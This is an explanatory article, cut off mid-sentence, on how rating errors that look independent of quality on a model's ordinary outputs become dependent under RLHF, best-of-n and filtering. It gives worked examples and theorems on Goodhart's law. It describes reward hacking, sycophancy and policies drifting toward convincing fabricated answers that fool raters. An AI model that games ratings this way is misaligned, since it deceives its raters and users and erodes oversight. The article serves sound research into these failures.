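# Rating error that is independent of quality on ordinary AI outputs but not on outputs optimized for the rating

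## Quality, rating and error on two sets of outputs

Developers train AI language models partly on ratings. Human raters, or automatic graders that stand in for them, score a model's outputs, and training shifts the model toward outputs that score well. Raters make mistakes, and whether those mistakes are independent of quality depends on which outputs are being rated. The mistakes can be independent of quality on the outputs a model ordinarily produces but not on outputs that training or filtering has selected for high ratings, even if the same raters apply the same standards to both. Independence on ordinary outputs therefore doesn't show that training on the ratings is safe, although people often assume it does because they expect the mistakes to average out.

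### Ratings and their errors

Let V stand for the quality of an output: how good it really is or, for a question with a definite answer, simply whether it is correct. Let U be the rating, the score or verdict that a human or an automatic grader gives. The rating error X is the rating minus the quality, so that

U = V + X.

An essay whose quality (V) is 6 out of 10 but which receives an 8 has an error (X) of +2. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use these letters in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make the same split in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, where a measure equals a goal plus a discrepancy. Both papers study Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The split defines the error but doesn't explain how raters go wrong. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post that applies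 the split to human ratings of AI-written research plans, acknowledges that X may be an artificial quantity. Measuring X also requires a way to determine V other than the rating. Researchers use gold labels for this, which are verdicts they trust because, for example, a program passed a full set of tests or an expert judged an answer with no time limit.

Many ratings are verdicts, not scores. V is then 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and U is 1 if the rater accepts the output and 0 if the rater rejects it. The false acceptance rate (papers call it the false positive rate) is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. X cannot be strictly independent of V here, because an error on a wrong output can only raise the rating and an error on a correct output can only lower it. For verdicts, independence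 instead means that raters are as likely to err on a wrong output as on a correct one, so the two rates are equal.

Learning theorists use a stricter version, random classification noise, in which the verdict on every item flips with the same probability η. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that learning is still possible because the noise preserves the expected ordering of the candidate solutions. The same reasoning applies to models rated by people. If a share p of a model's outputs is correct, raters accept a share η + (1 − 2η)p, which rises with p as long as η is below one half. With η = 0.1, raters accept 58 percent of outputs from a model that is right 60 percent of the time and 74 percent from one that is right 80 percent of the time, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16 but the better model still ranks higher.

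*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) contrasts such uniform flipping with noise whose probability depends on the item, as it often does in practice. This difference affects whether repeated ratings can correct the errors. A redrawn error is one that a rater makes afresh at each rating, and it averages out over repeated ratings. A persistent error is one that a particular output tends to cause each time somebody rates it. If one rater in ten would misjudge an output, a majority vote of three independent raters is wrong about 3 percent of the time. If nine in ten would misjudge it, the vote is wrong about 97 percent of the time, and adding more raters makes a wrong result even more likely.

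### How ratings change a model

A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The base policy is the model before anyone optimizes it for the rating, and its outputs are the ordinary outputs. The optimized policy is either the model after training on the ratings or the base policy with its outputs filtered by rating.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on human ratings or on a model of those ratings. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

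A reward model predicts human ratings and replaces the raters during training, when there are far too many outputs for people to read. It is usually trained on comparisons. In an early system, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), raters watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model gave the clips total scores r₁ and r₂, and predicted that a rater would prefer the first with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). When training uses a reward model, U is the reward model's score, and X contains both the raters' mistakes that the reward model has learned and further mistakes of its own.

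Best-of-n draws n outputs from the model for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest rating. The outputs that users see then follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary outputs, so best-of-n yields an optimized policy without changing the model.

KL divergence measures how far one policy's distribution of outputs is from another's. For an optimized policy π and a base policy π₀, it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as π favors outputs that π₀ would rarely produce. A KL penalty subtracts β times this divergence from the reward U, so that training maximizes E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where E denotes an average. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues describe its main purpose as keeping the policy near the outputs on which the reward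 model was trained, in the hope that the reward model's errors are small there.

### Unbiased, uncorrelated, independent

People easily confuse three properties of the error. An error is unbiased if it averages zero: E[X] = 0. It is uncorrelated with quality if it shows no straight-line tendency to rise or fall as quality rises: Cov(X, V) = 0. It is independent of quality if its whole distribution, including its spread and the frequency of extreme values, is the same at every level of V. An error can easily have the first two properties and lack the third:

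- Half of the outputs have quality 1, and their ratings are exact (X = 0).
- The other half have quality 0, and their ratings are off by +2 or −2 with equal chance.

This error averages zero overall and within each half, and its covariance with quality is zero. But it still depends on quality, because only the bad outputs have any error. The good outputs are rated 1 and the bad ones 2 or −2, so anyone who keeps only the top-rated outputs keeps only bad ones. Giving the error the same variance at every level of quality would not fix this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error with zero mean and equal variance at every level, but with extreme values that are more likely on worse outputs. In their example, as selection on the measure gets stricter, the expected value of the goal tends toward minus infinity.

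Independence implies zero correlation (when the variances are finite) but not zero bias. A rater who adds one point to every rating makes an error that never averages out but doesn't change any ranking. Evidence that raters are right on average is therefore of little use in predicting what happens when someone selects outputs by their ratings.

A high correlation between rating and quality can be falsely reassuring. If the error is independent of quality and its standard deviation is ε times that of quality, the correlation is 1/√(1 + ε²), so an error with half the standard deviation of quality still leaves a correlation of about 0.89. That figure summarizes the bulk of the outputs and is little guide to the few with the highest ratings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that correlation alone is not a strong argument that maximizing a measure is safe.

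### Independence is relative to a policy

Each of these is a property of a distribution of outputs, which the policy determines. The overall pattern can therefore change even if the raters would rate each output exactly as before.

Filtering outputs by rating is enough on its own to make error depend on quality, even when the two are independent on the base policy. Suppose the rating is the sum of quality and error, each set to 0 or 1 by a separate fair coin toss, and keep only the outputs rated at least 1. All the remaining outputs with quality 0 have an error of 1, compared with only half of those with quality 1. The filtering does no harm in this example, since it raises average quality from 1/2 to 2/3. Theorems on selection give the conditions under which quality keeps rising as the filter becomes stricter.

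A shift toward outputs that the base policy seldom produced can do more damage. Take an invented question-answering model. Of its wrong answers, 99 in 100 are plain mistakes, which raters let through 10 percent of the time. One in 100 rests on a convincing fabricated source, and raters let those through 90 percent of the time. The false acceptance rate on the base policy is 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90, or 10.8 percent. If raters also turn down 10.8 percent of right answers, their errors are equally common on right and wrong answers, and independence holds. Suppose that training on the ratings then changes the mix until half of the wrong answers rest on fabricated sources. The false acceptance rate climbs to 50 percent, though no rater has become any more gullible. In general, if e(y) is the chance that raters accept a wrong output y, the false acceptance rate under a policy π is

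Σ π(y)e(y) / Σ π(y), with both sums running over the wrong outputs.

Training on ratings changes π, and it rewards moving probability toward wrong outputs with a high e(y). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly lists the unusual outputs that a policy produces after reinforcement learning among the common sources of error in preference data.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed, which tracks the true reward well as long as the cars behave like human drivers. Optimizing average speed led the autonomous cars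 to block highway on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,000. The correlation also broke down in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in RLHF, and in a toy gridworld. A positive correlation between proxy and true reward is a weaker property than independence of the error from quality, but it too can hold on one policy's outputs and fail on another's.

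### Why people assume independence

Theorists assume independence partly because it makes the analysis easier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume it "for simplicity" everywhere except in their worst case, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call it a simplifying assumption of earlier work before they drop it. A theorist who assumes independence can describe quality and error separately and ask which is more likely to take extreme values. Otherwise, the theorist must specify how the two vary together. There are infinitely many ways to do that, and Majka and El-Mhamdi work through two.

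The assumption also fits a natural view of how raters make mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes noise in annotations to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain errors, none of which is obviously linked to the output's quality. Researchers have long built such errors into their tools. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that raters have "a constant probability of making an error". *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes simulated teachers that flip their preference with a fixed probability.

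Independent rating errors are fairly harmless. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models kept most of their accuracy after the experimenters flipped 30 percent of the preference labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model with a quarter of its training labels corrupted at random scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, close to its result on clean labels. It scored 0.757 with half of the labels corrupted and 0.532, near chance, with all of them corrupted. In both papers, however, the experimenters added the errors themselves, without regard to what the outputs contained, so the results don't show whether actual raters' errors are independent.

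There is reason to doubt that rating error is independent of quality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that most disagreements among annotators stem from factors such as underspecified tasks and response style, not from simple noise. Disagreement is not the same as error, but style is a feature of the output, and a policy can learn to produce more of whatever style gets higher ratings. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls independence a "really strong" assumption, because more complicated plans are likely both to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. It adds that dependence could sometimes help, since some very good outputs, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. Kwa and colleagues, who need independence for several of their theorems, write that it "seems to be violated in practice".

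People hope the independence assumption will guarantee that optimizing for the rating does no worse than picking outputs at random, even if it achieves little. If the error X and the quality V are independent, keeping only the outputs rated above some threshold never lowers expected quality. This guarantee applies when the outputs being filtered come from the same distribution on which independence holds, and it covers that distribution's rare outputs too.

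Several kinds of evidence bear on whether that hope is justified. Theorems give exact conditions, but those conditions concern distributions of quality and error that researchers can seldom observe. Where a task has known correct answers, experimenters can replace the human rater with an automatic grader and compute the error on every output before and after optimization, but then they are not studying a person. Studies of human raters are more direct but much scarcer. The central one reports that RLHF made raters more likely to accept incorrect outputs in question answering and coding, and critics have since seriously challenged its training setup. Deployed systems also provide examples. Lambert treats the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic as a case of over-optimization, but outsiders can rarely inspect the ratings behind such an episode.

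## What selection by rating does to an independent error

If the rating error X is independent of quality V on the base policy's outputs, selecting outputs by rating raises average quality or leaves it unchanged. The size of the gain depends on how often the error takes extreme values. After most kinds of selection, error and quality are no longer independent among the selected outputs. The guarantee that average quality won't fall also requires full independence. If the error only averages zero at every level of quality, the top-rated outputs can be worse than a random draw from the base policy.

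### Reweighting outputs by rating

Take a single prompt, and let p(v) and p(x) be the densities of quality and error over the base policy's outputs. Under independence their joint density is the product p(v)p(x). The simplest model of optimization multiplies each output's probability by a weight w(U) that depends only on the output's rating. The new joint density is

q(v, x) = p(v) p(x) w(v + x) / Z,

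where Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Quality and error remain independent only if q is a function of v times a function of x, so w(v + x) must split in the same way. Its logarithm must then be a term in v plus a term in x, and when quality and error vary continuously only a straight line has that property. The weight must therefore be exponential, w(u) = Ce^{λu} for some constants C and λ.

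RLHF with a KL penalty has exactly such a weight at its optimum. Let π\*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(U(y)/β)/Z. For any policy π,

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*),

where the average on the left is over outputs of π. Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the best policy. Kwa and colleagues reach the same exponential form with Lagrange multipliers. The weight exp((v + x)/β) splits into exp(v/β) times exp(x/β), and independence survives.

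Under the optimized policy, quality has a density proportional to p(v)·exp(v/β), which is what training on V itself with the same β would produce. The error has a density proportional to p(x)·exp(x/β), so large positive errors become more common. The average error grows with λ = 1/β at a rate equal to the error's variance under the new density, so it rises whenever the error varies at all. Ratings that were right on average for the base policy become too high on average for the optimized one, even though the error is still independent of quality. The shift in the error distribution also uses up part of the permitted KL divergence, because the total is the sum of the divergences of the quality and error distributions.

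A cutoff gives zero weight to every output rated below a threshold and equal weight to the rest. Best-of-n gives an output rated u the weight n·F(u)^{n−1}, where F(u) is the share of base outputs rated below u. Neither weight is exponential in the rating, and both generally make error and quality dependent. A cutoff can only lower the correlation between them, because poor outputs need a large positive error to pass and good ones don't. Best-of-n also lowers it when the ratings are Gaussian.

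Average quality cannot fall, however. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, proves this for cutoffs in two steps. First, with the error fixed at some value x, an output passes a threshold t if its quality is at least t − x, so the average quality of the outputs that pass is at least the average over all outputs. Second, this holds for every x, so it also holds after averaging over x. The first step requires independence, because the distribution of quality has to be the same at every value of the error. The argument extends to any weight that never decreases as the rating rises, including best-of-n and the exponential weight.

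### Two Gaussian examples

Weighting a Gaussian variable u by e^{λu} shifts its mean by λ times its variance and leaves its variance unchanged. Suppose quality and error are independent Gaussians with mean zero on the base policy and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and training reaches the exact optimum for β = 0.5, so that λ = 2. Average quality rises by 2 × 1² = 2 and average error by 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, so the average rating rises by 2.5, and a fifth of that rise is error. The KL divergence is λ² times the variance of the rating, divided by two, which is 4 × 1.25 / 2 = 2.5 nats. Quality accounts for 2 of these nats and error for 0.5. Training on quality itself at the same KL divergence would have raised quality by √5, or about 2.24, so the error reduces the possible gain by roughly a tenth.

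If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, keeping the top 1 percent of outputs by rating means keeping those rated above about 3.29. Among these outputs, quality and error each average about 1.88, and their correlation is about −0.82, compared with zero before the cutoff. An output of quality 1 needs an error of at least 2.29 to pass, and the average error among passing outputs of that quality is 2.63. Among passing outputs of quality 3, the average error is 0.99.

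The rating also predicts quality less well within the selected group, where its correlation with quality is only 0.30, compared with 0.71 over all outputs. Selection still improves quality, since the kept outputs are on average nearly two standard deviations better than the base average. A strong negative correlation between error and quality on optimized outputs is therefore not evidence of harm by itself. However, a cutoff is somewhat inefficient. Keeping the top 1 percent puts the new policy ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the base policy, and the exponential weight would have raised quality by 2.15 standard deviations at that distance.

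### How the error's tail limits the gain

Gaussian examples are favorable because extreme Gaussian values are so rare. A very high rating needs high quality, a large error or some of each, and the most likely combination depends on how quickly larger values of each become improbable. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that a Gaussian value at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1 percent chance of being at least five above it. A high rating is then very unlikely to come entirely from one component, and a typical top-rated output has a moderate amount of both. If the densities of quality and error instead fall off like exp(−√|x|), a typical top-rated output gets its high rating almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error.

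A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential, so that e^{sx}·P(X > x) tends to infinity for every s > 0. Power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, and Gaussians are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove results for both cases, and their Theorems 4 to 6 all assume that error and quality are independent. (The printed statement of Theorem 4 omits the condition, but the paper elsewhere lists it as a requirement.)

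- **Theorem 4** concerns KL-penalized training. If error and quality are both light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality under the optimal policy grows without bound as β goes to zero.
- **Theorem 5** concerns a cutoff t and a heavy-tailed error. If the tail of quality is lighter by a factor that grows faster than t, expected quality above the cutoff returns to the base average as t rises.
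- **Theorem 6** concerns a cutoff and an error whose tail is so light that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero, as it does for a Gaussian. Expected quality then grows without bound, provided that quality has no upper limit.

The proof of Theorem 5 relies on how flat a heavy tail is. An output of quality v passes the cutoff with probability P(X > t − v). When t is very large and the tail is heavy, this probability is almost the same for v = 0 as for v = 5, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. Some outputs pass because of exceptional quality, but they are too rare to matter because V has the lighter tail. But with a Gaussian error, each extra unit of quality multiplies the chance of passing by a factor that grows with t. If quality has a much heavier tail than the error, almost all the selection pressure goes into quality.

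Theorem 4 also needs a qualification for errors whose tails fall exactly like e^{−x/b}, which the definition above counts as light. For such an error, E[exp(X/β)] is infinite when β is b or less, and the penalized objective then has no maximum. The theorem holds without this qualification for tails lighter than every exponential.

For heavy-tailed errors, the KL penalty fails and the objective has no maximum at any β. Kwa and colleagues show that some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average rating at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, suppose the error X satisfies P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1. The base policy produces an error above 10,000 once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces such errors once in a thousand outputs, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the average rating by 15 with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. If the error is independent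 of quality, average quality doesn't change. Other policies can also score highly, and Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would always find the ones described here.

Penalizing chi-squared divergence instead would exclude them. This divergence averages the squared relative change in each output's probability, and it is about a million for the policy just described. According to a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use it in their paper on correlated proxies to bound the gap between proxy and true reward. The commenter calls the approach restrictive because the new policy cannot make any outcome exponentially more likely than the base policy does.

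Kwa and colleagues call a complete loss of the gain "catastrophic Goodhart". One reader of the original post objected that being no better off than before optimization isn't very bad. The reply was that they had borrowed "catastrophic" from the machine learning term "catastrophic forgetting", and that if error is independent of quality, average quality can't fall below the base model's. An alignment method that doesn't improve on the base model is still a failure for anyone who relied on it.

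Many quality measures have a maximum, such as full marks or simply being correct. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, treat best-of-n for bounded quality and an independent error. Their result depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls at large values. Call the limiting steepness λ\*. As n grows, expected quality approaches

m(λ\*) = E[V·exp(λ\*V)] / E[exp(λ\*V)],

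where the averages are over the base policy. Three regimes follow:

- Gaussian error has λ\* = ∞, and expected quality approaches the best available.
- Laplace error, whose density falls like e^{−|x|/b}, has λ\* = 1/b. Expected quality levels off between the base average and the maximum.
- Heavy-tailed error, such as a Student-t, Pareto or log-normal error, has λ\* = 0. Expected quality returns to the base average.

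Suppose a base policy is right half of the time, and a reward model scores each answer as 1 if correct or 0 if wrong, plus an independent error. If the error is Laplace with scale b = 1, the highest-rated answer is correct at most 73 percent of the time, however many answers are drawn. With b = 0.5, the limit is 88 percent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same kind of plateau when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is one-sided exponential. Expected quality levels off at about 0.90 if the error averages 0.1 and at about 0.58 if it averages 1.

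The regimes also differ in speed. With Gaussian error and quality spread evenly up to its maximum, the remaining gap shrinks like 1/√(log n), so halving it means raising the number of draws, n, to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000. With Student-t error, the expected quality of the answer can peak at a small n, after which more draws lower it. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. For a base policy that is right half the time, Gui and colleagues compute that the best n is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22 to 24 for five.

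Their simulations drew up to 512 candidates and set the overall correlation between score and quality at six levels from 0.5 to 0.95. For Student-t errors with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, quality eventually declined at every level, though a higher correlation shifted the decline and made it milder. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 draws, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall back. A simulation that stops too early can therefore miss the decline. This may have happened in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results for log-normal error, in which quality rose, fell and then rose to a new high. They caution that the computation may be unreliable, and Gui and colleagues' theorem implies that any such second rise must eventually reverse.

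Averaging ratings from more raters doesn't make a heavy-tailed error light-tailed. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* proposes averaging independent evaluations to smooth out heavy tails, but doubts that human ratings would be independent enough. Even if they were, averaging five ratings with the x⁻³ tail above would make an extreme error about 25 times rarer, but the tail would still fall like x⁻³.

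Some evidence suggests that the tails of actual reward models are light. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable under Llama that a policy that used it 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They tested only two fairly small reward models, and they measured the tail of the rating U and inferred the tail of X from it.

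According to Theorem 4, quality cannot fall as optimization proceeds if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a decline in 2023. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in that experiment may have had heavier-tailed errors than open reward models.

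### Errors that are unbiased but not independent

The guarantee can fail under the natural weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of quality, E[X | V = v] = 0, and is light-tailed at each level. Under this assumption, raters could make errors of different sizes on good and bad outputs but would favor neither on average.

Return to the reward model that aims at 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, with half of the base policy's answers correct. Let the errors be Gaussian with mean zero in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 on correct answers and 1.5 on wrong ones:

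| Answers kept | Share of all answers | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50% |
| Rated above 1 | 38% | 66% |
| Rated above 3 | 2.3% | 50% |
| Rated above 5 | 0.02% | 7% |

Mild selection helps because correct answers score higher on average. But the scores of wrong answers vary more, so wrong answers get most of the highest scores and strict selection hurts.

A KL penalty does not prevent the reversal. When error depends on quality, the optimal policy gives quality a density proportional to p(v)·exp(v/β)·E[exp(X/β) | V = v]. For Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ(v), the last factor is exp(σ(v)²/(2β²)). The combined exponent is v/β + σ(v)²/(2β²), so the error's variance dominates once β is small. As β falls in this example, accuracy peaks at 60 percent at β = 1.25, returns to 50 percent at β = 0.625 and drops to 38 percent at β = 0.5. In the earlier example with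 an independent error, β = 0.5 raised quality by two standard deviations.

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for best-of-n. If quality v is bounded, and the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation σ(v) that varies continuously with quality and peaks at a single level, then expected quality converges to that level as n grows. Selection ends up favoring the outputs that raters judge least consistently. Best-of-n therefore converges to the worst outputs if σ(v) peaks there, loses its entire gain in the limit if σ(v) peaks exactly at the average quality, and still converges to the best outputs if σ(v) peaks at those.

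In the simulations, quality ranged from −1.73 to 1.73, with an average of zero. When the noise was greatest on bad outputs, the quality of the selected output began to fall within 512 draws at four of the six correlation levels. The largest decline was 1.94, which made the selected output worse than a random pick. In one of the cases where quality fell, the score still ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83 percent of the time. When the noise was greatest on good outputs, the selected output's quality was highest at 512 draws at all six levels.

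Making the rater more accurate can reduce the benefit of selection. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard Gaussian, and the error has variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. As the rating cutoff rises, expected quality approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because almost all the top ratings come from the noisy band, and within it a Gaussian error favors outputs near the upper edge. Their comparison still holds, because expected quality would grow without limit if the error had variance 4 at every level of quality. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that selection worked under independence because raters overestimated very good outputs as much as mediocre ones.

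The loss can also be unlimited. An exercise in the same post is to find an error that averages zero at every level of quality but makes selection worse than chance, and *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* solves it with a coin-toss error that grows quickly as quality falls. In one version, quality has density e^{−|v|}/2, so its average is zero. Outputs with nonnegative quality are rated exactly. An output of negative quality v has an error of plus or minus v² − v with equal chance, so an output of quality −10 has an error of +110 or −110 and is rated either 100 or −120. Suppose we keep only the outputs rated at least 100. A good output passes if its quality is at least 100, which has probability e^{−100}/2. A bad output passes if its quality is −10 or lower and the coin toss is favorable, which has probability e^{−10}/4. Almost everything that passes is therefore bad, with an average quality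 of about −11, and raising the threshold lowers that average without limit.

The errors in that construction get enormous, and the appendix leaves the case where their variance is bounded as a further exercise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang settle that case with an example in which the error has the same variance at every level of quality. They let the density of the error fall like a power law with exponent 4 + 1/(1 − v), where v is the quality, which is never positive. The tail therefore gets slightly thicker as outputs get worse, which is enough to make the loss unlimited.

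### Dropping unbiasedness as well

Majka and El-Mhamdi study errors whose average can also change with quality. Their first case is a pair of jointly Gaussian variables, with variance a for quality, variance b for error and covariance c between them. Above a high cutoff m, expected quality is approximately

m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and covariance c = 0, quality makes up 80 percent of a very high rating, the same proportion as in the first Gaussian example. This falls to 71 percent when c = 0.25 and rises to 100 percent when c = −0.25. The negative covariance raises the proportion because raters then tend to underrate good outputs, so an output needs higher quality to reach the cutoff.

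Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality has a larger variance than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive and that quality rises with the cutoff. Without that assumption, a + c can be negative, and stricter selection then lowers quality. But a + c is also the covariance between rating and quality on the base policy, so developers could detect this failure on ordinary outputs. Jointly Gaussian variables have the same linear relationship at extreme values as at ordinary ones, so they are a poor model of ratings that are reliable on ordinary outputs but misleading on optimized ones.

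In their second case, quality is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger on worse outputs. The error's density falls like x^{−b} from a minimum value η. Above a high cutoff m, expected quality is approximately (η/m)^{b−1}, so it approaches zero, the lowest possible quality, as m rises. It falls faster when the tail is lighter (larger b). With η = 1 and a cutoff of 100, expected quality is about 0.0001 for b = 3 and 0.000001 for b = 4. A lighter tail is safer when error is independent of quality, but here it ties huge errors more closely to very low quality, even though it makes them rarer overall. Predicting quality above the cutoff therefore requires knowing which outputs have the large errors, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

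### Objections to the independent-error model

The error X = U − V can be defined for any rating U, but assuming that it is independent of quality V restricts how the rating can behave. Independence implies that the covariance of rating and quality equals the variance of quality, so ratings must rise by one point, on average, for each extra point of quality. A rater who adds only half a point for each extra point of quality violates this condition, but the violation is harmless and rescaling the ratings fixes it. A rating unrelated to quality also violates the condition, since the covariance of X and V is then minus the variance of V. On a scale that stops at 10, an output of quality 10 cannot have a positive error.

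The discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes a defense of the model. Some properties of a research plan, such as a solution to a real technical problem, raise its rating because they make the plan better. Others, such as sophisticated wording and an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan. If the two sets of properties vary separately, an independent additive error is a reasonable first approximation. A critic in that exchange asked whether this defense was circular. The critic had argued earlier that additivity and independence arise naturally in systems subject to small disturbances, where every relationship is roughly linear, and that strong optimization takes a system out of that range.

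Training also differs from reweighting by w(U) because it may not treat outputs with the same rating identically. A neural network learns general habits from the outputs that scored well, and it may adopt a persuasive style more readily than a correct method. If the change in an output's probability depends on anything besides its rating, independence can fail even when the KL-penalized objective would have preserved it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* lists such training biases among its caveats, along with evidence that reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy than best-of-n does for the same amount of optimization.

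One reviewer of the post considers independence implausible because people choose a proxy that works in the domain they know, and optimization can lead outside that domain. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more artificial faces than human ones. A capable expert usually forms a sound opinion of a research proposal, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The base policy may produce such proposals so rarely that its ordinary outputs give no sign of them.

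## Why checks on ordinary outputs miss errors that selection finds

A natural way to test raters is to sample a model's ordinary outputs, get gold labels for them, and compare how often the raters err on right and wrong answers. These error rates are averages, so they can be equal even if some wrong answers are far more convincing than others. Filtering by rating would then remove most of the wrong answers and leave the convincing ones. The sample may also contain none of the rare outputs that strong selection would favor.

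### A changed mix of wrong answers

Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and a rater accepts each correct answer with probability 0.64. Of the wrong answers, 90 percent are plain mistakes, which a rater accepts with probability 0.3. The other 10 percent are convincing, and a rater accepts those with probability 0.9. The false acceptance rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. The false rejection rate is also 0.36, so whether a rater errs is independent of whether the answer is correct.

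Now three raters judge each answer separately, and we keep only the answers that all three accept. A correct answer survives with probability 0.64³, or 0.262. A plain mistake survives with probability 0.027 and a convincing one with probability 0.729. Convincing mistakes make up a tenth of the wrong answers before the filter and three quarters afterwards. Fresh raters who see the surviving answers therefore accept 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75 percent, of the wrong ones. They still reject 36 percent of the correct ones, because all correct answers in this example are equally easy to recognize. The filter also raises the share of correct answers from 50 to 73 percent.

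The fresh raters are needed to tell redrawn errors from persistent ones. The original three raters accepted every surviving wrong answer, so their verdicts would give a false acceptance rate of 100 percent whichever kind of error was responsible. Fresh raters are no more likely than usual to accept a wrong answer that survived because of redrawn errors, but answers that cause persistent errors mislead them too.

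A short formula gives the size of the effect. Let e be the chance that a rater accepts a particular wrong answer, and let ē be its average over the wrong answers. Among the wrong answers that one rater has accepted, a second rater accepts a share

ē + Var(e)/ē.

Here that is 0.36 + 0.0324/0.36, or 45 percent. If e were the same for every wrong answer, the variance would be zero and the share would stay at 36 percent. An audit with one verdict per answer gives 36 percent in both cases, so it cannot detect the difference. Differences between answers account for only about 14 percent of the variance in verdicts on wrong answers in this example, but the three-rater filter still doubles the false acceptance rate.

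| Raters who must all accept | Answers kept | Correct among those kept | Wrong answers that a fresh rater accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 36% |
| 1 | 50% | 64% | 45% |
| 2 | 29% | 72% | 60% |
| 3 | 18% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% | 88% |
| 7 | 5% | 48% | 90% |

False acceptance can thus double while quality improves, so a rise in it is not by itself evidence that a model has become worse. After the three-rater filter, 70 percent of the answers that a single fresh rater accepts are correct, compared with 64 percent on the base policy. But the rater's verdict has become misleading, because raters now accept 75 percent of the wrong answers and only 64 percent of the right ones. A fourth round of filtering therefore lowers accuracy from 73 to 70 percent. With seven raters, accuracy falls below that of the unfiltered model.

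The eventual decline depends on the assumption that no correct answer is as persuasive as the convincing wrong ones. As the number of raters grows, the only answers left are those with the highest chance of acceptance. If some correct answers were accepted 95 percent of the time, eventually only they would be left, and the false rejection rate would fall as well.

### When all wrong answers are equally convincing

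If raters accepted every wrong answer with probability 0.36, fresh raters would still accept 36 percent of the wrong answers that survived filtering, however strict the filter was. Requiring three acceptances would make 85 percent of the surviving answers correct, and requiring seven would raise that to 98 percent.

More raters per answer would help in that case, but more answers would not. Suppose that one rater judges each answer, and the developer keeps drawing answers until the rater accepts one. That answer is correct with probability 0.32/(0.32 + 0.18), or 64 percent, no matter how many draws the developer can afford. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a version of this for best-of-n with accept/reject ratings. If the base policy is correct with probability p, the false acceptance rate is α and raters never reject a correct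 answer, accuracy approaches

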